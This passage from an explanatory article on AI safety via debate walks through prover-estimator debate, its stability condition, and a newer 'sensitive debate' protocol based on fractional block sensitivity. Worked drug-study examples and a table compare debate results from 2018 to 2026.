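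The proof also doesn't give a way to build Bob. It starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth, which would require knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy.

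### The stability condition

If Bob may doubt everything a little, he could also use this against a true claim, so the theorem requires Alice to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the main claim. This must hold at every level of the debate.

Suppose the main claim is that more than half of six studies support a drug, and four do. The claim would be false if only three did, so to make it look certainly false, Bob has to say that at least one of the four doesn't support the drug. He can do this least conspicuously by spreading the doubt evenly, giving each of the four a 75% chance of supporting it. An error of 0.25 in each study then causes an error of 1 in the main claim, so ρ is 4.

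With ρ = 4 and one level of studies, the starting reward is 1/16, differences in the first consistency check count for a quarter of their size, and differences from the human verdict count in full. If Bob admits that the claim is true, Alice gets 1/16. If he says it is certainly false, he has two options:

- He can give honest probabilities for the studies. These imply that the main claim is certainly true, so he has contradicted himself by 1, and Alice gains 1/4.
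- He can give each of the four studies 75%, which avoids the contradiction. Alice then picks one of them, a person confirms that it supports the drug, and she gains 1 − 0.75 = 1/4.

Either way, lying costs Bob four times as much as telling the truth.

Now suppose there are 99 studies and exactly 50 support the drug. Losing any one of the 50 would overturn the majority, so ρ is 50. If the designer still sets the rewards for ρ = 4, Bob can give each of the 50 studies a 98% chance of being right and claim that exactly one of them is wrong. Alice gains only 0.02, which is less than the 1/16 she would get if Bob told the truth. Bob therefore does better by denying a true claim.

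When the stability condition fails, the protocol can reject true answers, but its guarantee against false ones still holds. It deals with obfuscated arguments by rejecting all fragile arguments, because it can't distinguish the honest ones from the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by arguing that human judgements are imprecise, so we should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on every one of them being right. That is convincing for a review of drug studies but not for a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate an argument that looks sound. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

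The designer could allow more fragile arguments by setting ρ to 50, but an honest Alice's reward would fall from 1/16 to 1/2,500. In general, her reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), and training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. Even with ρ = 4, ten levels would require about a million debates.

The theorem covers problems where the correct answer, whether yes or no, has an argument that people could check in T steps. If T is polynomial, these are the problems in both NP and co-NP, with an oracle for human judgement. Alice must also know a stable way to break up the argument and be able to answer every subclaim herself. One such breakdown is enough, even if many others are unstable.

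The guarantee applies to a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice's answers at equilibrium are wrong on at most a fraction 5ε of them, where ε is a target the designer chooses. To reach that target, Bob needs an amount of computation that grows with ρ^(2d+2). In a deep debate, this is less than the computation needed to check all q^d claims at the bottom only if ρ is less than about the square root of q.

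### How few questions are enough?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, offers a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one. After d levels, a person judges the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

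The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many bits an algorithm must read. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. If changing a set of subclaims would overturn the main claim, their weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate.

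Suppose Alice's main claim is that more than half of 90 studies support a drug, and she backs it by saying that 60 do. The main claim is false only if at least 15 of those 60 don't support the drug, so Bob gives each of the 60 a weight of 1/15, for a total of 4. If the main claim is false, a random pick from the 60 has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a study that doesn't support the drug.

The weights can differ. Suppose the claim also depends on one safety trial. That trial could overturn the claim alone, so it needs a weight of 1, which brings the total to 5. Bob then picks the safety trial one time in five and each of the 60 studies one time in 75. To set the weights, he needs to know how the claim depends on its subclaims, but not which subclaims are wrong. The weights are easy to find for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule he might have to consider every combination of subclaims.

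If Alice's main answer is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer, and about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching a lie. Each debate needs one human judgement. If every claim splits into q = 90 subclaims, there are about 5.9 billion claims at the bottom level, but the number of debates needed stays the same because it depends on ρ and d, not q.

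The paper also proves that this is close to the best possible. Any method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most δ, needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions. With the numbers above and an error rate of 1%, the minimum is about 1,000. The proof shows that if a checker asks only m questions, some set of changed answers would overturn the main claim, but the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different, since otherwise one answer could settle many claims.

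This bound applies to each argument separately, which makes the protocol instance-optimal. If the best way of breaking up a particular claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, no other method can settle that claim with fewer than about ρ^d questions. An ordinary lower bound shows only that some problem in a class is hard, so a method could still do unnecessary work on easier ones.

The limit counts Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the judge's, so it doesn't mean people must always answer ρ^d questions. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human judgements to one, but the debaters would then have to work through all q^d claims. A designer can therefore save human time by using more computing time.

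The new protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to adapt his probabilities to Alice, which should make training more stable, although the paper reports no experiments that test this.

The sensitivity measure also connects debate to Chen and colleagues' work on single provers. If changing a fraction ε of the oracle's answers can't change a computation's result, the computation's sensitivity is at most 1/ε. Their method needs no opponent, but it requires the whole computation to be written as a circuit in advance. In the debate protocol, Alice can decide how to break up each claim when she reaches it.

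### What the later results gave up

The table compares the four results. "With an oracle" means that the computation may ask for human judgements.

| Result | Power of honest debaters | Model of the judge | Problems covered | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: original debate | Unlimited | Polynomial-time algorithm | All of PSPACE | Optimal play; no random steps |
| 2024: doubly-efficient debate | Roughly the time the task itself takes, if K is small | Oracle with fixed or random answers | P and NP with an oracle; MA if answers are random | Alice writes out the full argument; debaters can predict human judgement |
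| 2025: prover-estimator debate, corrected in 2026 | Bob needs a limited multiple of Alice's power | Oracle with fixed answers | Stable problems in both NP and co-NP, with an oracle | Few subclaims at a time; Alice can answer them all; correct on average |
| 2026: sensitive debate | Alice can answer her subclaims; Bob can calculate the weights | Oracle with fixed answers | The same stable problems | Sensitivity at most ρ at every level; about ρ^d debates |

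Without an oracle, nobody can prove that the later results cover less than PSPACE, because even P and PSPACE might be equal. With a random oracle, they cover less than PSPACE. For example, the earlier question of whether an oracle approves an odd number of 2^n texts is in PSPACE but outside NP and MA. Two debaters with unlimited computing power can settle it in n rounds.

When the halving method is used to count primes, both of Alice's counts must be right in each round, so there are two subclaims and ρ is also 2. With 100-bit numbers there are 100 levels, so a Bob who can't tell which half is wrong has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of reaching Alice's mistake, the same as the earlier judge who picked halves at random. In the 2018 theorem, Bob knows every true count, so he finds the mistake in a single debate.
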